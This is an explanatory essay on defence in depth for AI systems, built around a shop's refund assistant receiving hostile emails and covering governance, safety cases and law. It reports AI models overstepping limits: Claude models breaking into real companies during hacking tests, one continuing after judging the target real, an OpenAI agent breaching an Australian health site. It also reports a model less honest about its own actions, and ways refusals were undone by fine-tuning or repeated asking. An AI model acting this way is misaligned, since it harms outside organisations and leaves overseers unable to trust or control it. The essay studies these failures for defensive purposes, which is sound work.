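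The contrast between rules and judges is still fairly convincing, because it reappeared when Yang repeated the tests with other versions of the judges. The exact percentages are much less certain, so a company should measure its own.

### Ten thousand hostile emails

The study's percentages can give a rough idea of how the choice of layer would affect the refund assistant. The figures below are illustrative because they assume that the percentages apply to the shop. Yang measured how layers overlap when checking technical commands, and did not test a model that handles refunds.

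Suppose the shop receives 10,000 hostile emails over a few years and the model obeys 200 of them. The shop is considering a judge, built on a similar model, that would miss 49% of these 200, and a rule layer that would miss 12% of them. Each email that gets through leads to one refund of at most £50.

| Layer added after the model | Share of the 200 missed | Emails that get through | Maximum loss with the £50 cap |
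|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | £10,000 |
| A similar judge | 49% | 98 | £4,900 |
| A rule layer | 12% | 24 | £1,200 |

If the shop had used the judge's ordinary miss rate of 10.5%, it would have expected 21 emails to get through instead of 98. Using the rule layer's ordinary miss rate would have done no harm, since it gives 27 instead of 24.

If the shop adds both layers, at most 24 emails get through. Multiplying again gives 12, but that assumes the rule layer works as well on the emails that both the model and the judge got wrong as it does on others. The shop could check this by running the judge and the rules on emails that its model has wrongly obeyed.

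The cap limits the cost of each miss instead of stopping emails, so it has no miss rate to multiply. Without it, 24 refunds of £900 each would cost £21,600.

An average miss rate of 12% can also hide large differences between kinds of fraud. The shop's payment code blocks refunds on other people's orders, but it can't detect a lie about a cracked lamp. If 176 of the 200 emails requested refunds on somebody else's order and 24 contained such a lie, the code would miss those 24, or 12%. If the two kinds were equally common, the same code would miss 100 emails, two more than the judge.

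### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine several methods to make the AI itself safe. Dung and Mai considered how far seven of these methods could fail for the same reasons:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, using written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
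- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person chooses the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and developers train a stronger system on the results.

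They then asked which of seven conditions might defeat each method. The table rearranges their results by condition.

| Condition | Methods it might defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
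| A model learns early in its training to pretend to be safe | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many others | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
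| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest to use with current models, but they overlap the most in what might defeat them. Every condition that might defeat human feedback might also defeat the other two. Collusion is the only condition in the table that might defeat some of the three but not all. Human feedback does not rely on a second AI system, so it could back up the others against collusion. Combining the three could still make other failures rarer.

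Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because only the last condition in the table counts against both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them. The combination is still theoretical, since they knew of no highly capable general system trained through debate.

The analysis rests on argument rather than measurement, and it covers whether a method might fail under a condition, not how often it would. Dung and Mai's discussion also contradicts their table in places. For example, they warn that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as vulnerable to neither. The exact number of shared weaknesses therefore matters less than the broad pattern that similar training methods tend to depend on the same assumptions.

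Dung and Mai left monitoring and governance out of their comparison, but consider them promising layers because they are so different from the seven methods it covers. If a model has learned to appear safe when it isn't, more feedback may only reinforce that behaviour, while a limit on its permissions still works.

### When another layer makes things worse

All the calculations so far assume that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan both questioned this. Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technologies such as nuclear power, argued that safety devices add parts and connections to a system, which create new ways to fail that its operators may not understand. Sagan, who studied nuclear weapons safety, argued that backups can also make people less careful, because each person expects someone or something else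 to catch a mistake.

Knight and Leveson make a similar point about hardware in a footnote, where they note that redundancy can reduce reliability by adding components that may break. Software layers can also interfere with each other. For example, the shop might add a filter that deletes suspicious lines from emails before the assistant reads them. If the filter deletes a line that contains the order number, the assistant may refund the wrong lamp, even though both programs did what their designers intended.

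Adding layers can also block far more legitimate use than expected. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards one at a time, the results implied that the full set would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test prompts. It actually refused 83%. They built the set to study overlap rather than to serve customers, but a company that added up separate test results in the same way could greatly underestimate how many legitimate requests its safeguards would refuse.

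A new layer can make people less careful, and we can calculate how much less careful they would have to become to cancel its benefit. Suppose a clerk who checks every refund misses 10% of the fraudulent ones, and the shop puts a filter in front of her that misses 20%. If she stays equally careful and the misses are independent, only 2% of frauds get through. If she starts to trust the filter and misses 60% of the frauds that reach her, 12% get through, which is more than the 10% that got through without the filter. The filter does more harm than good only if she misses more than 50% of the frauds that reach her, which is five times her original rate.

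That could happen if the clerk gets into the habit of approving requests. The shop can check by adding a few made-up fraudulent requests to her queue before and after it installs the filter. If she catches noticeably fewer of them afterwards, the shop can show her fewer routine refunds or remove the filter.

Designers can also arrange layers so that the extra complexity causes delays instead of accidents. Knight and Leveson describe a signalling system around Gothenburg in which Swedish State Railways ran two programs and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed. A fault in one program could stop a train needlessly, but it could not turn a light green unless the other program made the same mistake. The shop could likewise hold a refund for a person to check whenever its judge and its rules disagree.

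The objection is also much weaker against some layers than others. A £50 cap takes a few lines of code and does not depend on anyone's attention. Narrower permissions make a system simpler, because the assistant can do fewer things and so fewer combinations can go wrong. Neither layer depends on recognising an attack, so neither gives the clerk much reason to trust the emails that reach her.

Perrow and Sagan's argument is strongest against adding layers similar to those already in place. In Yang's study, adding a third Claude judge to Haiku and Opus reduced joint misses only from 29 to 26, counting escalation as a catch. For that gain, a company would have to run another model on every action, handle its false alarms and maintain one more component that could fail.

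## Who chooses, tests and answers for the layers

Somebody has to decide whether a third judge is worth adding, keep it running and notice if it stops. According to premise 5, safeguards keep working only if someone is responsible for them. Governance means the roles, decisions and rules an organisation uses to take that responsibility.

Some governance decisions are themselves layers of defence. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Training had left these faults in the model, and cancelling the release kept them from reaching customers.

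Most governance works less directly. For example, a rule that somebody must test the shop's filter every month affects whether the filter stops fraudulent emails. When this kind of governance fails, it can disable several layers at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose the shop has three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks, so one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. In the Christmas rush, a manager switches all three off for a week to clear a backlog. If attacks arrive evenly through the year, the share that succeeds is

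$$\frac{1}{52} \times 1 + \frac{51}{52} \times 0.001 \approx 2.0\%$$

This is 20 times the rate the shop thinks it has. Making all three layers perfect would only reduce the actual rate to 1.9%, because nearly all the successful attacks come in that one week. A rule against switching off more than one layer at a time would reduce it far more.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the exercises, in which a model had to find a piece of hidden data on a simulated network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude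 breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and adds that the test environments lacked what Anthropic called standard safeguards.

The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic found it in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls decisions about AI, reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Misconfiguration also explained test incidents at Meta and Google that year.

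The isolation depended on a network setting, because a sentence in a prompt can't disconnect a machine. Before each exercise, a short script could have tried to open an outside website and cancelled the exercise if the site loaded. Either company could have run it. When two organisations share a safeguard, each can easily believe that the other is looking after it.

Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. This is mostly fair, because the models had been misinformed, but they responded very differently to the same kind of mistake. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the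 exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after working out that the company was probably real. In two of its four runs, it wrongly concluded that the company was part of the test.

A third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The configuration explains how the models reached the internet, but the damage they did there also depended on their judgement.

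Two of the three victim organisations had not noticed anything through their own monitoring either before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it made its disclosure.

### How long it took to tell Australia

Detecting a failure helps the victim only if somebody reports it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent on questions about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

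| Delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From OpenAI's email until the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

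The first delay is the easiest to excuse, because OpenAI found the breach in a review of what it called billions of test and training runs. The second is harder to defend, because the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and anybody else could have used the same flaw while OpenAI investigated. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic, which had fewer runs to examine, contacted its victims three days after finding the incidents.

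OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the responsible minister said staff checked the inbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. Nobody began to deal with the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the delay may have done little harm on this occasion, but it was still a failure in both organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's procedures had not been good enough. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian inquiry will also examine why the government's systems did not detect the breach.

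### Six jobs

The shop can avoid most of these problems by making somebody responsible for setting an acceptable level of risk, naming an owner for each layer, controlling changes, testing the whole system, arranging audits and reporting incidents.

An organisation should set the acceptable risk before it sees any test results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the assistant achieves. This is simple when the harm is financial. The shop might accept losing £2,000 a year to false refund claims because checking every claim would cost £15,000. British safety regulation is stricter about physical harm and requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An organisation has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

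It also matters who bears the risk. The shop risks its own money, but when a company uses AI to rank CVs, the company saves staff time while applicants risk losing interviews. The company therefore shouldn't decide alone how many unfair rejections are acceptable.

Each of the shop's layers should have one named person who answers for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a name rather than a committee or a job title. They also ask for the date the arrangement took effect and a number that somebody else can check, and they want someone to have used or tested the power to stop the system. The finance manager might own the £50 cap. If the head of customer service wants to raise it, she has to ask him, and he writes down his answer and his reasons.

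The named person could become a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, not by how it turned out. They would also protect people who object, citing the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished.

Controlling changes means nobody alters the model, the prompt, the tools or the limits without a record, a test and a way to undo the change. Hardy's compiler was harmless until somebody gave it one more permission. The same could happen to the refund assistant if a developer connects it to the shop's marketing list. That change would make sense for the marketing team, but it would also give an attacker thousands of addresses to steal.

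### Testing the whole system

Separate tests of each layer can miss faults in the connections between them. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, the company's filter correctly flagged a harmful answer, but the software around it kept delivering the text. The shop therefore needs end-to-end tests, which send an attack through the complete system and check whether any money moves.

It could build a copy of the system with test accounts and send it 200 fraudulent emails. Suppose none of them gets a refund. That is reassuring, but the shop doesn't yet know which layers did the work. It can find out by switching off one layer at a time and sending the same emails again:

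| Layer switched off | Refunds paid on the 200 emails |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Input filter | 0 |
| Judge | 3 |
| Payment rules | 41 |

In this made-up example, the payment rules were the only thing stopping 41 of the attacks, so a bug in them would do far more harm than a bug in the filter. The filter caught no attack in these emails that the other layers would have missed, so the shop should look for attacks that only the filter catches before it renews the contract. It should also send 200 honest emails through and count how many are wrongly refused.

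An end-to-end test should include the people. The shop could trigger an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without warning the staff, and time how long refunds take to stop. This could uncover problems before a real incident, such as the person on call not having the password.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company tests its research systems by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI assesses the combined protections at three stages (research, use by its own staff and release to customers), and a model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. Testing the protections together is better than checking each barrier separately, although models that have learned to recognise tests might not use every method they know.

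### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide this work into three lines of defence:

- Operators run the system and own its risks. At the shop, these are the customer service staff and the engineers.
- Risk oversight sets limits, questions the operators' decisions and checks that they keep to the rules.
- Internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs, and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines.

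A small shop has no internal audit department, so the owner might handle oversight, and an outside accountant could examine the refunds once a year.

The three lines of defence may all depend on the same information, in which case they are not three separate layers. Suppose the engineers produce a weekly report of refunds, and a bug leaves out refunds made after midnight. If the risk manager reads this report and the auditor checks that she has read it, all three will miss a fraudulent refund made at 1 a.m. The auditor should start from the bank statement, which doesn't depend on the report.

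The lines also need enough authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A group that can only recommend is a weak check on leaders who are in a hurry. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before leaving the company, believes its leaders are often in a hurry. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his argument that the problem is the culture of moving from one launch to the next, which new rules alone won't fix. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

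Culture is hard to check from outside, but audits can provide some evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms for Apollo, which will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

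Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These are reasonable terms for a voluntary audit, though thezvi points out that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors also can't stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this the usual position of outsiders at AI companies, who can ask, warn or publish.

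### What the developer does and what the shop does

The shop didn't train its model and can't inspect the training, while the developer has no access to the shop's order records. Some layers therefore have an obvious owner, but others need work from both companies.

| Safeguard | Developer's part | Shop's part |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Train the model, test it and publish the failure rates | Test it on the shop's own kinds of email |
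| Filters | Maintain any that come with the model, and explain what they block | Choose and test any others, and review wrong refusals |
| Permissions and refund limits | Provide tools that support narrow permissions | Set the limits and enforce them in the payment code |
| Monitoring | Look for attacks that appear across many customers' accounts | Look for unusual refunds |
| Human approval | Make it possible for software to pause an action | Decide which refunds need approval, and give staff time to read them |
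| Updates | Announce them early and keep the old version available for a while | Repeat the end-to-end tests before switching |
| Incidents | Warn every deployer that a newly found flaw affects | Tell affected customers, and send the developer the emails that caused the failure |

If the shop buys a finished assistant from a software company that built it on someone else's model, three parties are involved, and the software company takes over much of what the right-hand column lists. The contract should then specify who can switch the assistant off outside working hours.

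Monitoring shows why both parts matter. A fraudster who tries the same hidden line on 500 shops may appear only once in each shop's records. The developer could spot the pattern, but it can't tell which refunds were false unless the shops report them.

Incident reports work best when organisations send them before completing a full investigation. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and allows it to supply the details later. The Medicare delay would have been much shorter if OpenAI had followed the same rule and reported by telephone.

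### Writing the argument down

All these checks produce a lot of documents, which may still not show whether the system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from aviation to healthcare now use it.

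A very small safety case for the shop might have three parts:

- Claim: fraud through the assistant will cost the shop at most £500 a day.
- Argument: the assistant can pay money only through the payment code, and that code enforces a £500 daily limit.
- Evidence: a list of every key that can authorise a refund, test results showing that the code rejects any refund over the limit, and a record of changes to the limit.

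A critic can use the argument to work out where to look. Suppose the assistant can run an old script that still contains a working payment key. The test results for the payment code are correct, but the claim is false because money can also leave through the script. Someone who read only the test results would have no reason to look for the script.

Every safety case also needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), by a doctoral student in York's safety research community, explains that a boundary drawn too narrowly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one drawn too widely includes risks the designer can't control. A developer's safety case for a model can't cover the shop's old script, and the shop's safety case can't establish what happened in training.

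Long doubts that the method will work for highly capable AI, because applying it soon raises unanswered scientific questions. He also notes that safety engineers usually consider a system's intended use rather than deliberate attacks. Engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, as Feakins and colleagues point out, but an AI system that reads emails from strangers needs both.

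### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, shortly after pausing training because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines propose that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

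The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the company would use it:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses and gives its own estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
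3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

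Senior leaders' performance reviews would also take account of safety, and auditors would have enough access to check the case. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the causes, notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings.

The individual vetoes are an improvement on a group that can only recommend, but they are less independent than they look. The leaders who hold them all work for the same company, read the same document and may own shares that lose value if a model is late. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and some technical staff. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would help judge the layers, because an attack that the third layer stops is evidence that the first two failed.

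By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI still sets the guidelines itself and can change them.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues had already criticised the way AI researchers use safety cases, mainly for their timing. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. In much of the work on frontier AI, researchers concentrate on the decision to deploy and argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour.

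An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and flight tests are only part of the evidence that it is safe. Similarly, a developer that wants to stop its model from helping with biological weapons should explain what it removed from the training data, how it trained the model afterwards and how it will monitor users. It shouldn't rely only on a test in which the finished model refused.

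They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made. To avoid this, they recommend tools that safety engineers have used for decades. A hazard log lists each way the system could cause harm and the actions needed to control it. A risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. For the shop, one entry in the log might read: "Judge approves a refund for an undamaged lamp. Remaining loss at most £50 per claim. Accepted by the finance manager on 3 March. Review in June."

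OpenAI's proposal answers part of this criticism because it applies during training. But it starts with reinforcement learning, after the company has chosen the model's design and most of its training data. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider some risks before development begins, such as a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's difficulty in monitoring GPT-6 Astra suggests that this concern was justified.

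Their own example of a safety case is only a sketch. It leaves blank the percentages by which each safeguard reduces dangerous outputs, and filling them in convincingly is the hardest part. So the criticism shows that current safety cases start too late and leave out too much, but not that a complete one is possible for a frontier model.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. It treats a general-purpose model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface.

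Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must also test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised this kind of threshold.

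The strictest duties for systems depend on how they are used. The CV-ranking tool is high-risk because it affects who gets a job. Its supplier must manage its risks throughout its life and design it to record logs, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. The employer, as deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the tool's operation, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the shop has far fewer duties under the Act.

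An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, July 2026, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). A job applicant rejected by a faulty tool before 2 December 2027 can still use older laws on discrimination and data protection.

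In the United States, the main binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits, which California's law doesn't require. Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules and will support state laws until it does.

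Other widely used frameworks are voluntary:

| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Force at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most powerful models, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, logs, human oversight, robustness and duties for deployers | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
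| California's frontier AI law | A published safety framework and incident reports | Binding |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Four continuing activities: govern, map, measure and manage risks | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI, which an outside body can certify | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases | Documentation before a frontier training run continues | Voluntary |

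The framework from NIST, the American government's standards institute, gives the shop a useful list of things to think about, but there is no fine for ignoring it. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, means that an auditor has checked a company's procedures for managing AI. It doesn't mean that a particular assistant will resist a hidden instruction, so customers should still ask for test results.

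Voluntary and binding rules can overlap in one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 draws on ISO/IEC 42001 to explain how the company meets the European and Californian laws. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers models used inside the company only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight. Rules that cover only released products would miss models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, a research model that was never meant for release.

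### Passing the blame

Treating safety as a property of the system can let the companies involved blame each other when something goes wrong. If the shop's assistant pays out £10,000 on forged claims, the developer can say that the shop chose the permissions, and the shop can say that it didn't train the model. If the assistant leaks a customer's address, the customer may not get an apology from either company.

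The slogan doesn't justify this, because it leaves open who should have prevented the harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for a better rule, under which the cost of an accident generally falls on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

Suppose 2,000 shops use a model with a flaw that makes it follow instructions hidden in receipts. The developer could fix the flaw for £500,000. If it doesn't, each shop has to spend £1,000 on a filter, a total of £2 million, so the developer should fix it. But each shop should be responsible for its own refund cap, which costs perhaps £200 of a programmer's time, because the developer doesn't control the payment code and can't install one.

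This rule also has problems. A shop can't choose a sensible safeguard if the developer hides the model's failure rates, so the developer also needs a duty to disclose them. A large developer may write a contract that makes the shop liable for every loss, and a small shop can't negotiate. If courts used the rule to find a single responsible party, everyone else would have less reason to maintain their safeguards, which could undermine defence in depth. The rule works better if it assigns responsibility for each safeguard separately, so that the developer answers for the model's training and the shop for its cap, even when both fail in the same incident.

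After the misconfigured tests, Anthropic said it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular had run the environment. This is a good approach for a company with a partner, provided that the partner takes it too.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have kept its agent off the live internet, which the company now considers the responsible way to train frontier models. That would have taken less work than making every website in the world secure against its agents. Services Australia still had to close the hole in its own server, because a human hacker could have used it too.

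## Where the surrounding layers are missing or the model can attack them

Developers and deployers normally want safeguards to work, even if they disagree about who should maintain them. Someone who downloads a model to write malware would rather remove its safeguards, and laboratory testers often switch them off to see what a model can do. A sufficiently capable model might look for ways around them. The argument for defence in depth needs the most support in these cases.

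### A model on somebody else's computer

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. A fraudster who does so chooses the tools, the permissions and the system prompt. The developer can't filter the requests, read the logs or close the account. The model still has its refusal training, but that is easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) consistently undid earlier attempts to make open models resist tampering.

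Getting past a model's refusals may not even require retraining. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers overcame this by asking again a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

A thief who copies a closed model's parameters has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, and may have a more dangerous model. The thief gets the strongest model without waiting for open ones to catch up. The developer may also have left hazardous knowledge in the model, assuming that filters would keep that knowledge from the public.

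In both cases the developer can't get the copies back. The only layers left are those trained into the model and those that protect its potential victims.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that has never learned dangerous information is harder to misuse than one trained to withhold it. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on all the data and the others on data without most of the material related to biological threats.

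Their filter began with a simple search for suspicious terms. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. In a milder version, a classifier read the suspicious documents from the final phase and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

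To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tried a format in which the model scores each answer without being shown the others. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

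The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on texts about biological threats | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles | Kept its protection | Soon lost its protection |
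| A prompt containing 16 sample questions and answers | Resisted partly | Resisted better |
| A passage that contains the answer | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning together with such a passage | Failed | Failed |

The two methods have largely different weaknesses, as premise 4 requires, and the models with both did best overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text could read it without a model. This is less reassuring if that person is a novice who needs the model to explain it.

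The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost $136 if each rents for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could cheaply run thousands more. They have more hope that a shortage of good training data will hold attackers back, because the datasets used in their experiment cost over $200,000 to make.

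That hope is weaker when the material is public. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of the training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 110 sequences from viruses that infect humans partly restored the missing abilities. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that such a model may retain some harmful knowledge despite the filtering. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well on open protein models but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

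Filtering training data also removes facts better than it removes tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models did not consistently become harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because each appears in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. Filtering is therefore more useful against biological weapons than against fraud or hacking. A model that can write and repair software already knows much of what a hacker needs.

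Developers of closed models could use filtering too, in case their models are stolen. The drawback is that approved biologists would get a less knowledgeable assistant. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. Their own models were small and uncompetitive, so we don't yet know how well any of this works on a frontier model.

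### What potential victims can do in the meantime

Open-weight models trail closed ones, which gives people some time to prepare. For hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. A long attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

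GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an equivalent open model would arrive between January and April 2027 if the gap stays the same. This estimate is rough, because AISI doesn't claim that open models will match the latest jumps in ability as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

AISI has also tested what a model like Astra can do without its safeguards, as a thief would run it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of the target, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

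The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks by themselves.

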